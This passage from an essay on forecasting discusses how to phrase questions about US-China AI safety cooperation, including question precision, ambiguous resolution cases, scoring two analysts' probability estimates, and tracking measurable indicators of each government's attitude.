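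A forecasting question can also be so precise that it leaves out relevant cooperation. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) resolves to yes only if the two governments publish a commitment to a specific shared test or framework by the end of 2027, backed by cabinet-level officials or their direct deputies. If American and Chinese officials quietly exchanged testing methods, as Sheehan recommends, the answer would still be no. The page showed a 25 percent chance, based on almost no trading, and the automated analysis below the question gave 7 percent.

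Even careful definitions leave hard cases. IST's forecasters argued at length over whether a deadly clash between Chinese and Indian soldiers in 2020 would have met their definition of Chinese military action. They couldn't tell from public information exactly where the clash happened or whether Chinese troops crossed the line of control. Someone has to be responsible for deciding such cases, preferably someone who hasn't made a forecast.

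Once the question is defined, two analysts who disagree about the Chinese government can each give a probability. Suppose one thinks it is indifferent to loss of control over AI and says 5 percent, while the other thinks it is increasingly alarmed and says 40 percent.

| | No such measure by the end of 2028 | Measure takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who says 5 percent | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Analyst who says 40 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 |

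Neither result would settle the argument about attitudes, since a worried government might still decide against mandatory tests. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in the CSET brief *Future Indices*, suggested instead gathering forecasts on many measurable trends and linking them to the broader scenario that policymakers care about. For Beijing's attitude, the forecasts could cover whether CnAISDA gets a budget for testing models, whether a regulator delays a model's release over concerns about loss of control, and whether either government uses the incident channel. Asking the same questions about Washington would produce numerical estimates of the gap between the two countries, which analysts could later check against events.
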